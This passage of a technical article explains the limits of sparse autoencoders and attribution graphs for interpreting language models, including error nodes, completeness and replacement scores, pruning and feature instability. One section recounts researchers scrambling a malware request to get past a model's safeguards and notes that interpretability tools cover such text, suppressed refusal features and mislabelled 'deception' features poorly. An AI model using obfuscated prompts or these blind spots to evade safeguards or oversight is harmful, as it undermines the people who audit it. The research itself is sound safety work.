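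Even without compounding, a small error in the activations can cause a large error in behavior, because squared error counts every direction equally while the model relies on some directions more than others. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's representation of a concept into two components. The smaller one, built from directions that make particular words more likely, held 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the same component of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the much larger component.

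A dictionary could therefore explain more than 90 percent of the variance in such a representation and still miss most of what affects the output. Nobody has shown that real dictionaries miss this component, and Shi and colleagues found no replication of the experiment. They also cite an opposite case, in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's behavior after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

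Newer SAEs show the same gap between the two measures. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and compared versions with target L0 values of 80 and 160. The higher L0 barely changed the variance explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions with the SAE in place.

Reconstruction error is a fair way to rank similar dictionaries by how well they preserve the model's behavior. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and changed only the size of the dictionary, the error and the damage to the model's predictions fell together along a smooth curve. But the error doesn't measure how much of the behavior any one dictionary captures.

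The missing part also complicates experiments in which researchers edit a feature. If they replace the activation with an edited reconstruction, they change the feature and delete the error at the same time, and either change could affect the output. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the remedy, which is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

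x′ = x + W_dec (f′ − f)

Here f holds the original feature activities and f′ the edited ones. The error stays in the activation, so it can't account for the change in behavior. But the edited activation may be unlike any the model produces naturally.

### Noise or structure

If the missing part of the activations were random noise, leaving it out might do no harm. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, where "dark matter" means the part of the activations that SAEs fail to explain. They studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text, fitted linear predictors on 150,000 of them and tested them on the rest.

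The first test predicted the squared length of the error from the activation. The predictions accounted for 70 to 95 percent of its variance, so how badly the SAE will rebuild an activation is largely predictable from the activation. Predictions from simpler information, such as which token it was, were much worse except in the first few layers. The second test predicted the whole error vector, including its direction, and accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variance, which Engels and colleagues summarize as about half. Shi and colleagues caution that this figure is an average over the separate numbers in the vector and may differ from the share of the total error that was predicted.

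Engels and colleagues infer that there are "large linear subspaces that the SAE is mostly failing to learn". This is evidence that the error has structure, though not necessarily that the structure is meaningful. The error is by definition part of the activation, so a linear prediction from the activation might recover some of it even if it were noise.

They came closer to testing for meaning by training new SAEs on the error. They split one SAE's error into the part they could predict linearly and the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. The two parts were about the same size. The new SAE for the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the nonlinear part, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. The differences are modest, but they suggest that the linear part contains more features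 that the original SAE had not learned.

When the researchers restored one part of the error at a time inside the model, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The predictions therefore depend on the nonlinear part too, even if it is noise.

It is still unclear what the nonlinear part of the error consists of. It may include a dense component, which can't be reduced to a short list of directions for a sparse dictionary to find. The SAE could also create some of the error itself, in which case that portion would be an artifact of the instrument rather than something hidden in the model. Some concepts may also be hard to represent with a dictionary of straight directions. Shi and colleagues cite a model that represents a character count along a curve, which an SAE can only approximate by using many directions.

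Later work supports the idea that the linearly predictable part of the error includes missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs trained only on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B. They left a smaller error than Google DeepMind's general-purpose SAEs for the same model, and less of it was linearly predictable. A dictionary with fewer subjects to cover seems to have room for features that a general one leaves out. But narrowing the subject did not eliminate the nonlinear error, which made up much of what remained.

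### Whether larger dictionaries would close the gap

Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of their reconstruction error to dictionaries that are too small, and their results give this some support. As they enlarged the dictionary for the 18-layer model, the error fell while L0 stayed roughly constant. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, both the error and L0 fell. Better training also helps. Only 7 percent of the features in OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE were dead, compared with 65 percent in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

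The difficulty is that the error falls more and more slowly, and it may not fall to zero. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to SAEs with about 60 active features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues give it as

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × M^(−0.317)

where *M* is the number of features. The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the first does not. Gao and colleagues fitted a similar formula to GPT-4 and also needed a constant term, which falls slightly as L0 rises. The table shows what the two formulas give for dictionaries of different sizes.

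| Features in the dictionary | Engels and colleagues: Gemma 2 9B, L0 about 60 | Gao and colleagues: GPT-4, L0 of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31% | 47% |
| 1 million | 22% | 31% |
| 16 million | 20% | 26% |
| 1 billion | 19% | 22% |
| No limit | 19% | 19% |

The close agreement in the last row may be a coincidence, since the models and SAE designs differ. The billion-feature row is an extrapolation, and the last row extrapolates even further. Shi and colleagues stress that a constant in a fitted curve does not prove that every method must leave that much out. The 18-layer model's cross-layer transcoder has an error of 11.5 percent, well below both limits, although it reconstructs MLP outputs in a much smaller model.

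Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant could come from unstructured noise in the activations. Shi and colleagues tested this idea by training SAEs on pure random data. The error scaled as dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. Halving the error therefore takes a dictionary about 14 times as large for GPT-2 small and more than 30 million times as large for the random data. A decline that slow is hard to tell apart from a constant error.

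Even if the error has no floor, reducing it can require a much larger dictionary. For SAEs trained on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole passages), *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents between −0.12 and −0.18 for error as a function of dictionary size. At those rates, halving the error takes a dictionary roughly 50 to 300 times as large. A larger dictionary is also not always better. He et al. found that SAEs with 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less reliably than SAEs with 16,000 when applied to attention outputs at the same L0. A larger dictionary can also divide the same concepts into different features.

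Engels and colleagues found that the extra features in larger dictionaries mostly reduce the linear part of the error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a given L0 as the dictionaries grew, though it fell somewhat in other layers. A better method of choosing which features to activate cut the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

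They also found that large and small SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. When someone uses a dictionary to check a model for problems, a concept may be missing because it appears in contexts that SAEs reconstruct badly. Repeating the search with a larger SAE is then a weak check, because the larger SAE will probably reconstruct those contexts badly too.

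## Error nodes and the share of a computation that a graph explains

An attribution graph includes error nodes, which represent what its transcoders fail to reconstruct. Researchers can measure how much of an answer depends on these nodes.

### Why the local replacement model always matches

Suppose one of the numbers in an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoders predict 7. The error node holds the difference, 3, which the local replacement model adds to the prediction to get 10. The local replacement model corrects every MLP output this way and uses the original model's attention patterns, so its final output matches the original's exactly.

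The local replacement model would match the original model just as exactly if the transcoders were useless. If they predicted zero everywhere, each error node would hold an MLP's entire output, and the local replacement model would still complete the Dallas prompt with "Austin". The graph would have no "Texas" feature, only the tokens, the answer and error nodes. The exact match therefore doesn't show how much of the computation the graph explains, which depends on how large the error nodes are.

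The correction works for only one prompt because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the error terms are specific to the input. If "Oakland" replaced "Dallas", the right correction might be −1 instead of 3. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the two models would respond alike to a change, which has to be tested in separate experiments.

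Error nodes also limit how far back a graph can trace a computation. An error node's value depends on the prompt, just as a feature's activity does, but the graph gives it no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". If the transcoders had no feature for Texas, the information that Dallas is in Texas might pass through an error node. The graph would then show the error node making "Austin" more likely, but wouldn't connect that node back to "Dallas".

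### The completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. For both, they drop the minus signs from the graph's edge weights and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. In the earlier invented example, the "Texas" feature received 2 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −0.5 from an error node. Without the minus sign, the inputs total 3.5, so "Dallas" supplies 57 percent, "state" 29 percent and the error node 14 percent. These are shares of everything that pushes the feature up or down, not of its final activity, because contributions that cancel out still count.

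A matrix *A* holds these shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. It describes direct influence only. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the influence through paths of two steps, multiplying again gives paths of three steps, and adding them all up gives the total influence of every node on every other:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and each entry of *B* is the total strength of all paths between two nodes. The series is finite because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop.

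Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out both scores for a graph with one output *t*:

replacement score = Σ B(t, p), over all prompt tokens p

completeness score = Σ w(v) f(v) ÷ Σ w(v), over the output and all features v

In the second formula, f(v) is the share of a node's input that comes from tokens or features rather than error nodes. The weight w(v) is the node's influence on the output, B(t, v), and the output itself has a weight of 1. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token or an error node. The influence of all the tokens and error nodes therefore adds up to 1, and the replacement score is the tokens' share.

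A very small graph shows the difference between the scores. The output takes 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature takes half of its input from a token and half from another error node. That makes three paths:

| Path | Strength | Free of error nodes? |
|---|---|---|
| token → feature → output | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | yes |
| error node → feature → output | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | no |
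| error node → output | 0.20 | no |

The replacement score is 0.40. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from the feature, while the feature has a weight of 0.8 and gets 0.5 of its input from the token:

completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 1.2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.67

The completeness score is higher because it measures how much of each node's immediate input is explained. It counts the full 0.8 that the output receives from the feature, even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained. The replacement score counts only paths with no error nodes between the prompt and the output.

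Longer paths widen the gap. In a chain where every node gets 80 percent of its input from the node or token before it and the rest from error, the completeness score is 0.80 regardless of the chain's length. The replacement score is 0.64 for two steps, 0.51 for three and 0.33 for five. The general relationship follows from the definitions:

1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) ÷ average path length

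The average path length is taken over all paths to the output, including those that start at error nodes, and stronger paths count for more. In the small graph it is 1.8 steps, and 0.60 ÷ 1.8 gives the missing 0.33. A completeness score of 0.9 can therefore mean that little is unexplained, or that much is unexplained but the paths are long.

### What real graphs score

Ameisen and colleagues publish both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They made one graph with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and another with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), each with 10 million features.

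| Transcoders | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

This is a single example, and other prompts can score much higher or lower. By the formula above, the average path has about two steps in the CLT graph and three in the PLT graph. Error makes up about a fifth of a node's input in both, so the CLT's much better replacement score comes mostly from having fewer steps at which error can enter. On another prompt, an analogy about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. If the original model does go through the extra steps, part of the CLT's higher score comes from leaving them out.

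Averages over many prompts are more informative. On 260 short passages, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores most, and that larger dictionaries gave diminishing returns. Zhuo and colleagues tested four kinds of CLT on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. The best averaged 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement over 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a library for training CLTs, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and prompts differ, so these figures don't show which transcoders are better.

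Even with good transcoders, between a fifth and two-fifths of the influence on an output typically begins at error nodes, as measured by the replacement score. How much that matters depends on what the error nodes contain.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed one fact stored in a model's weights and then made attribution graphs with a CLT trained before the edit, so they knew what the CLT was missing. On prompts that called for the new fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3. It barely moved on prompts about related, unchanged facts. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that the error nodes absorbed what the CLT could no longer model. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so a researcher who looked at that score alone could easily have missed the change. The local replacement model would have matched the edited model exactly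 throughout, because the error nodes make up any difference.

Error nodes can also dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, an office macro that searches for passwords, and scrambled most of the words in the request to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, and the graph showed features related to refusal active at the start of its turn. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal.

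They don't find this surprising, because the prompt is so unlike the text they trained the transcoder on. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange text on purpose. If transcoders generally do badly on such text, graphs will explain the smallest share of the computation on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reported on their joint efforts to reproduce and extend the method. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, their report (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues), says that "in many cases" error nodes are too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits.

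### What pruning costs

The scores above describe how well the transcoders do. The graph that a researcher reads explains less, because pruning has removed most of it. Ameisen and colleagues treat pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph, and give these figures for a prompt about an invented organization, the International Advanced Security Group:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
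|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The threshold is roughly the share of total influence on the output that the remaining nodes account for. Removing the 99 least influential nodes, from 236 down to 137, lowers the score by only 0.04. After that, each node matters more, and removing the last 28 lowers the score almost as much as removing the 82 before them. A person can take in 27 nodes far more easily than 236, but the smaller graph leaves more than 40 percent of the weighted input unexplained. The table gives only the more lenient score, and replacement scores for the same graphs would be lower.

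When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues prune a feature from a graph, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and token. The error nodes of a pruned graph therefore include features that the transcoder found and the researchers discarded, along with whatever the transcoder never found. Only what it never found is a failure of the transcoder, and a researcher can recover the discarded features by raising the pruning threshold.

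No principle determines where to set the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice arbitrary and say they made it by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret. An open library for making these graphs, *circuit-tracer*, uses the same default of 0.8 for nodes, with 0.98 for edges, according to the PyPI page for one version. The library also limits a graph to 7,500 features before pruning.

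### What the scores do not count

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a graph made from all of a model's own MLP neurons gets a perfect replacement score of 1.0. The graph needs no error nodes because it includes everything the MLP layers compute. But many of those neurons are polysemantic, which is the problem researchers built transcoders to avoid. The scores measure how much influence passes through nodes other than error nodes, so a node that nobody understands counts as much as one with an obvious meaning.

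Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects "Sally" in the first sentence directly to the answer. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the model attended to that word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

Older research explained this better. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, each with its own pattern of which tokens draw on which others. Some, called induction heads, connect a word to whatever followed the same word earlier in the text. Here, they connect the second "Aunt" to the word after the first. Because earlier methods could show this connection, Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as "a kind of regression".

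The scores can't reflect the gap because the method treats the original model's attention patterns as fixed. A path that runs from "Sally" through attention to the output therefore contains no error node and counts as fully explained.

The same thing happened when the researchers asked the model what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer, "B", to a feature that is active on the words after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year, which is the step a reader would most want to see. The researchers had to look outside the graph to find three "correct answer" features, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They write that missing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

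An attribution graph leaves out features that are off, because they contribute nothing to any other node. But a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature is off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about somebody well known. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, it does so partly because these features are off, and an ordinary graph of the answer doesn't show that.

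The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They can also add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. Neither method is a general search, because tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt. If a model gave a harmful answer because something had suppressed its refusal features, a graph of that answer could score highly and still omit the reason.

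The diagrams in Anthropic's case studies are much simpler than even a pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behavior these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that register that the prompt is a math problem. Omitting them is sensible in a diagram meant to show what is distinctive about a computation, but the 0.70 for a typical pruned graph therefore doesn't apply to the diagrams, which are what most readers see.

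Neuronpedia scores such diagrams with its version of the replacement score, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes as the fraction of influence that flows through the features a researcher has grouped. The score shows how much the grouping leaves out, but not whether the features in a group belong together or whether the group has the right name.

Labels can be wrong even when the subject is simple. Ameisen and colleagues report making "numerous mistakes" when they labeled addition features from examples of text. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this because they could check features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every possible case for a feature about refusal or deception. A wrong label also doesn't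 lower either score.

### Four meanings of "share explained"

Four kinds of figures could each pass for the share of a model that these tools explain:

| Figure | What it is a share of | Model and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 78 percent | The variance in the MLP layers' outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged over ordinary text |
| 50 percent | Prompts on which the replacement model, without corrections, predicts the same next token | The 18-layer model, on prompts chosen to be neither trivial nor wrong |
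| 0.80 and 0.61 | Influence in one attribution graph | The 18-layer model, on one sentence |
| About 25 percent | Prompts on which the researchers felt they had gained "satisfying insight" | Claude 3.5 Haiku, on prompts of the researchers' choosing |

Multiplying these percentages together gives a meaningless number, because they are shares of different things. If the transcoder explains 78 percent of the variance, the graph explains 61 percent of the influence and the researchers understand a quarter of the graphs, then 0.78 × 0.61 × 0.25 gives about 12 percent, but this is not the share of the computation that has been explained.

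The figures in the table can't be multiplied to get an overall share, because they are shares of different things (variance, prompts and influence) and come from two different models. Multiplying works when each figure is a share of the one before. For example, if 60 percent of a town's residents have a library card and half of those cardholders borrowed a book last year, then 30 percent of residents have a card and borrowed a book.

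The figures also measure the same failure more than once. A transcoder's reconstruction error lowers the variance explained, makes the uncorrected replacement model predict the wrong token, and appears in the graph as error nodes. If there are enough error nodes, the researcher also doesn't get a satisfying explanation. Multiplying the figures would penalize the method three or four times for one shortcoming, without any penalty for attention, which none of the first three figures covers.

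The figures don't reliably move together. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues further trained a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap between the predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure. But the unexplained variance hardly changed, and the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

Zhuo and colleagues found a similar mismatch between two of their CLTs. The one that left 32 percent of the variance unexplained had a higher replacement score (0.589) than the one that left 28 percent unexplained (0.577). They attribute the higher score to a larger number of active features, 452 per token compared with 360, which gave influence more paths around the error nodes.

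The figure of a quarter needs the most care, because it sounds most like an overall success rate. Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify precisely. They give no criterion for "satisfying", and they picked the prompts themselves, so the rate could be quite different for the questions users ask. They also write that even in the successes, their discoveries "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". A prompt can count as a success because its graph revealed one interesting step, and a prompt like the one about Aunt Sally can be a failure even though its graph contains few errors.

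Nobody has measured what share of a model's whole computation the tools explain, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present. Researchers know how large the error nodes are but not what they contain, and a single node might hold one missing concept or a thousand. The scores also exclude the reasons for attention patterns and the effects of inactive features, so even a perfect score would leave out an unknown amount.

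A graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" and point out that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To turn the scores into a figure for the whole model, researchers would need a representative set of prompts, an agreed definition of a single mechanism, and a way to count mechanisms that appear in many prompts. The "small fraction" that Lindsey and colleagues mention is an informed judgment rather than a calculated figure.

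### Recovering the missing attention

Attention is the gap that researchers have done most to close. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens, and the higher the score, the more information moves from one to the other. Kamath and colleagues found a way to divide this score among features. In simplified form, the score is

score = x_q · W x_k

where x_q is the activation at the token that receives the information (the query), x_k is the activation at the token that might supply it (the key), and W holds the head's weights. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of features, a constant and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features, one at each token, plus terms for the constants and errors. The researchers can then list the pairs that raise or lower the score most. They also calculate how much each head contributes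 to each edge in the graph, which tells them which heads to examine.

This explained much of how the model repeats "Sally" after "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the important heads seemed to follow two rules, one matching any name and the other specifically matching the names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt by connecting first names to titles like "Aunt" or "Mr." just before them. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what the heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

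In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried the answer responded to "correct answer" features on the words of option B. They always had some tendency to do so, and a stronger one when the context called for a choice between options. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on B and adding them to A or C. But they could not find out how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The graph suggested that features for 1945 and for the end of the war were involved, but error nodes hid the connections between the words.

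In one case, the new method revealed a mechanism that the old graphs could not have shown. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question says red. In both versions, similar features on the word "banana" contributed to the answer, and the main difference was in which heads carried the information. One set was active when the color matched the fruit, and another when it didn't. The researchers could turn "Yes" into "No" by changing the color features that these heads received. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

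To get the extra coverage, Kamath and colleagues tried replacing the attention layers with sparse units, just as transcoders replace the MLP layers, and also tried adding sparse autoencoders to the attention layers' outputs. With both approaches, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. The team settled on sparse autoencoders for the residual stream, which avoid this buildup but lose the simple linear connections through the MLP layers. As a result, an explanation may hold only for prompts very close to the one under study.

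The method also explains the attention scores but not the final attention pattern. The attention a token receives from a head depends on the other tokens' scores too, so a token with a modest score can receive most of it if the others score even lower. Researchers can look up those scores, but they have to find the important tokens by hand.

Work has continued on open models. OpenMOSS's complete replacement models include sparse units for attention, which in principle bring attention inside the graph. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead breaks down the space in which a head compares tokens. It examines two known uses of attention, picking out items of a given category and tracking which things belong together. The method finds the parts of the space that matter for each use and calculates how much of a head's score each part supplies.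 It also calculates how much of the score remains unexplained, which the completeness and replacement scores do not measure.

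## How a sparse dictionary imposes its own decomposition

Reconstruction error and error nodes show how much of a model's activations a dictionary misses, but they can't show whether the dictionary imposes its own decomposition. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, and when two are equally accurate, training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty. That penalty doesn't depend on how the model uses its activations.

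### Red circles and blue squares

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the problem with colored shapes. A smaller version of their example needs only two colors and two shapes. Suppose a model has four directions, r for red, b for blue, c for circle and s for square, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and its activation for a red circle is r + c. Two dictionaries with four features each can rebuild all the colored shapes perfectly:

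| Dictionary | Features | Rebuilds a red circle from | Error | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single properties | r, b, c, s | r and c | 0 | 2 |
| Combinations | r + c, r + s, b + c, b + s | r + c | 0 | 1 |

An SAE's encoder can learn features for single properties or for combinations of them. To detect a red circle, it adds the activation's red and circle components, which gives 2 for a red circle, 1 for a red square or a blue circle, and 0 for a blue square. A threshold of 1.5 then leaves only the red circle. If each active feature adds 0.1 to the loss, the penalty per input is 0.2 with single-property features and 0.1 with combination features. Training therefore favors the combinations, even though the model in the example represents color and shape separately.

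A researcher would see a different mechanism with each dictionary. Suppose a later layer responds to anything red. If the dictionary's features represent single properties, the attribution graph traces every such response to one "red" feature. If they represent combinations, the graph traces the response to "red circle" on one prompt and "red square" on another, and the researcher might conclude that the model has memorized two separate cases.

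The result also depends on the mixture of inputs, even when the model uses the same four directions. The combination dictionary's output always has equal amounts of color and shape, so it can't rebuild red alone. Its best attempt is a third of "red circle" plus a third of "red square", which leaves a third of the squared length unexplained. With the same penalty as before, a lone color or shape has a loss of at least 0.53 with combinations and 0.1 with single properties. The combinations can still have the lower average loss if lone properties make up less than about 19 percent of the inputs. Above that, the single properties have the lower loss.

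Leask and colleagues use three colors and three shapes, which makes six single properties but nine combinations. A dictionary with six features can't have a separate feature for each combination, but one with nine can. They therefore expect combinations to be more of a problem in larger dictionaries.

More data of the same sort doesn't always help identify the concepts behind it. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example in which a measurement comes out as u half the time and v the other half. There may be two equally common concepts, one of which always produces u and the other v. Or one concept may be present three-quarters of the time and produce u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a rarer concept always produces v. Both accounts predict an even split, so no number of measurements can tell them apart.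 Yet a v identifies the concept with certainty under the first account and leaves the two concepts equally likely under the second. Choosing between the accounts requires a further assumption, such as that each concept always produces the same measurement.

### Splitting and absorption

With eight features, a dictionary for the colored shapes could hold all four combinations and the four single properties. Every input would then need only one active feature, so this dictionary would have the lowest loss. But its "red" feature would be off for every red circle and red square.

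Researchers call it absorption when a specific feature takes over from a general one in cases that both should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay off for "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word.

In feature splitting, several specific features replace a single general one. Leask and colleagues cite an early SAE with one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger SAE had three features instead, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

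*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives figures for both effects in SAEs for one of Google's text embedding models. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" was active on 96 percent of the inputs with the prefix "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the closest equivalent was active on only 24 percent of these inputs, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed most of them. A separate "ab" feature was active on 87 percent of them.

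Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent. For instance, a feature labeled "deception" could be inactive during a lie about money if the dictionary had a separate feature for financial deception.

Splitting also makes graphs harder to interpret. When a model has to rhyme with "bent", its graph shows features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with one for "-ent" itself. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues can't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single one.

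### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries eventually arrive at the right features as they grow, even if they split features at first. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its members cannot be broken down further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by training eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. The smaller SAE's error should fall if an added feature carries new information, and rise if it duplicates something the SAE already represents. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE was therefore missing some information altogether.

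The features that did have counterparts are more relevant to neutrality. Some resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To see whether these were combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions of one SAE. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from an average of about four of its features. It split the "Einstein" feature into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

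These pieces help identify the features they came from. When given descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the pieces explained only about 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Although the experiment shows that "Einstein" can be divided, the pieces come from another sparse dictionary with its own size and its own limit on active features, so there is no more reason to think they are the model's own units than to think "Einstein" is.

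Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. This is sensible advice for a tool, though it would be odd for a neutral instrument. Ameisen and colleagues list both absorption and the lack of canonical features among the known limitations of SAEs.

### The same data with a different seed

An SAE begins training with random weights, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. If the activations alone determined the features, training with a different seed would produce the same features.

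Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seeds differed. Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing between the two sets. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

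Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35 percent of an average SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched features tended to be harder to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a researcher using any of the other eight seeds would have missed it.

The threshold of 0.7 is generous. In the example with colored shapes, "red" and "red circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the two dictionaries would count as sharing all their features. But most similarities Paulo and Belrose measured were either high or low, so borderline cases probably don't change their result much.

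A larger experiment was more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none.

The two studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions, which is a less demanding test. The training settings also affect how much the features depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds shrank as they added features or allowed more to be active at once, and grew with longer training. The overlap was also larger for SAEs with an older type of sparsity penalty.

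Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the unstable features matter. These features are active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. To compensate, they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, whereas stable features more often related to phrases and broader meanings. Most of what an SAE contributes therefore does not depend on the seed, although the result of a search for one rare concept still might.

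Some of the instability arises because different SAEs divide the same space in different ways. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared from run to run, but together they spanned much the same space. For example, the directions r + c and r − c span the same plane as r and c. If two SAEs learn different pairs, they recover the same plane, but a researcher who labels the four directions will think the SAEs have found different concepts.

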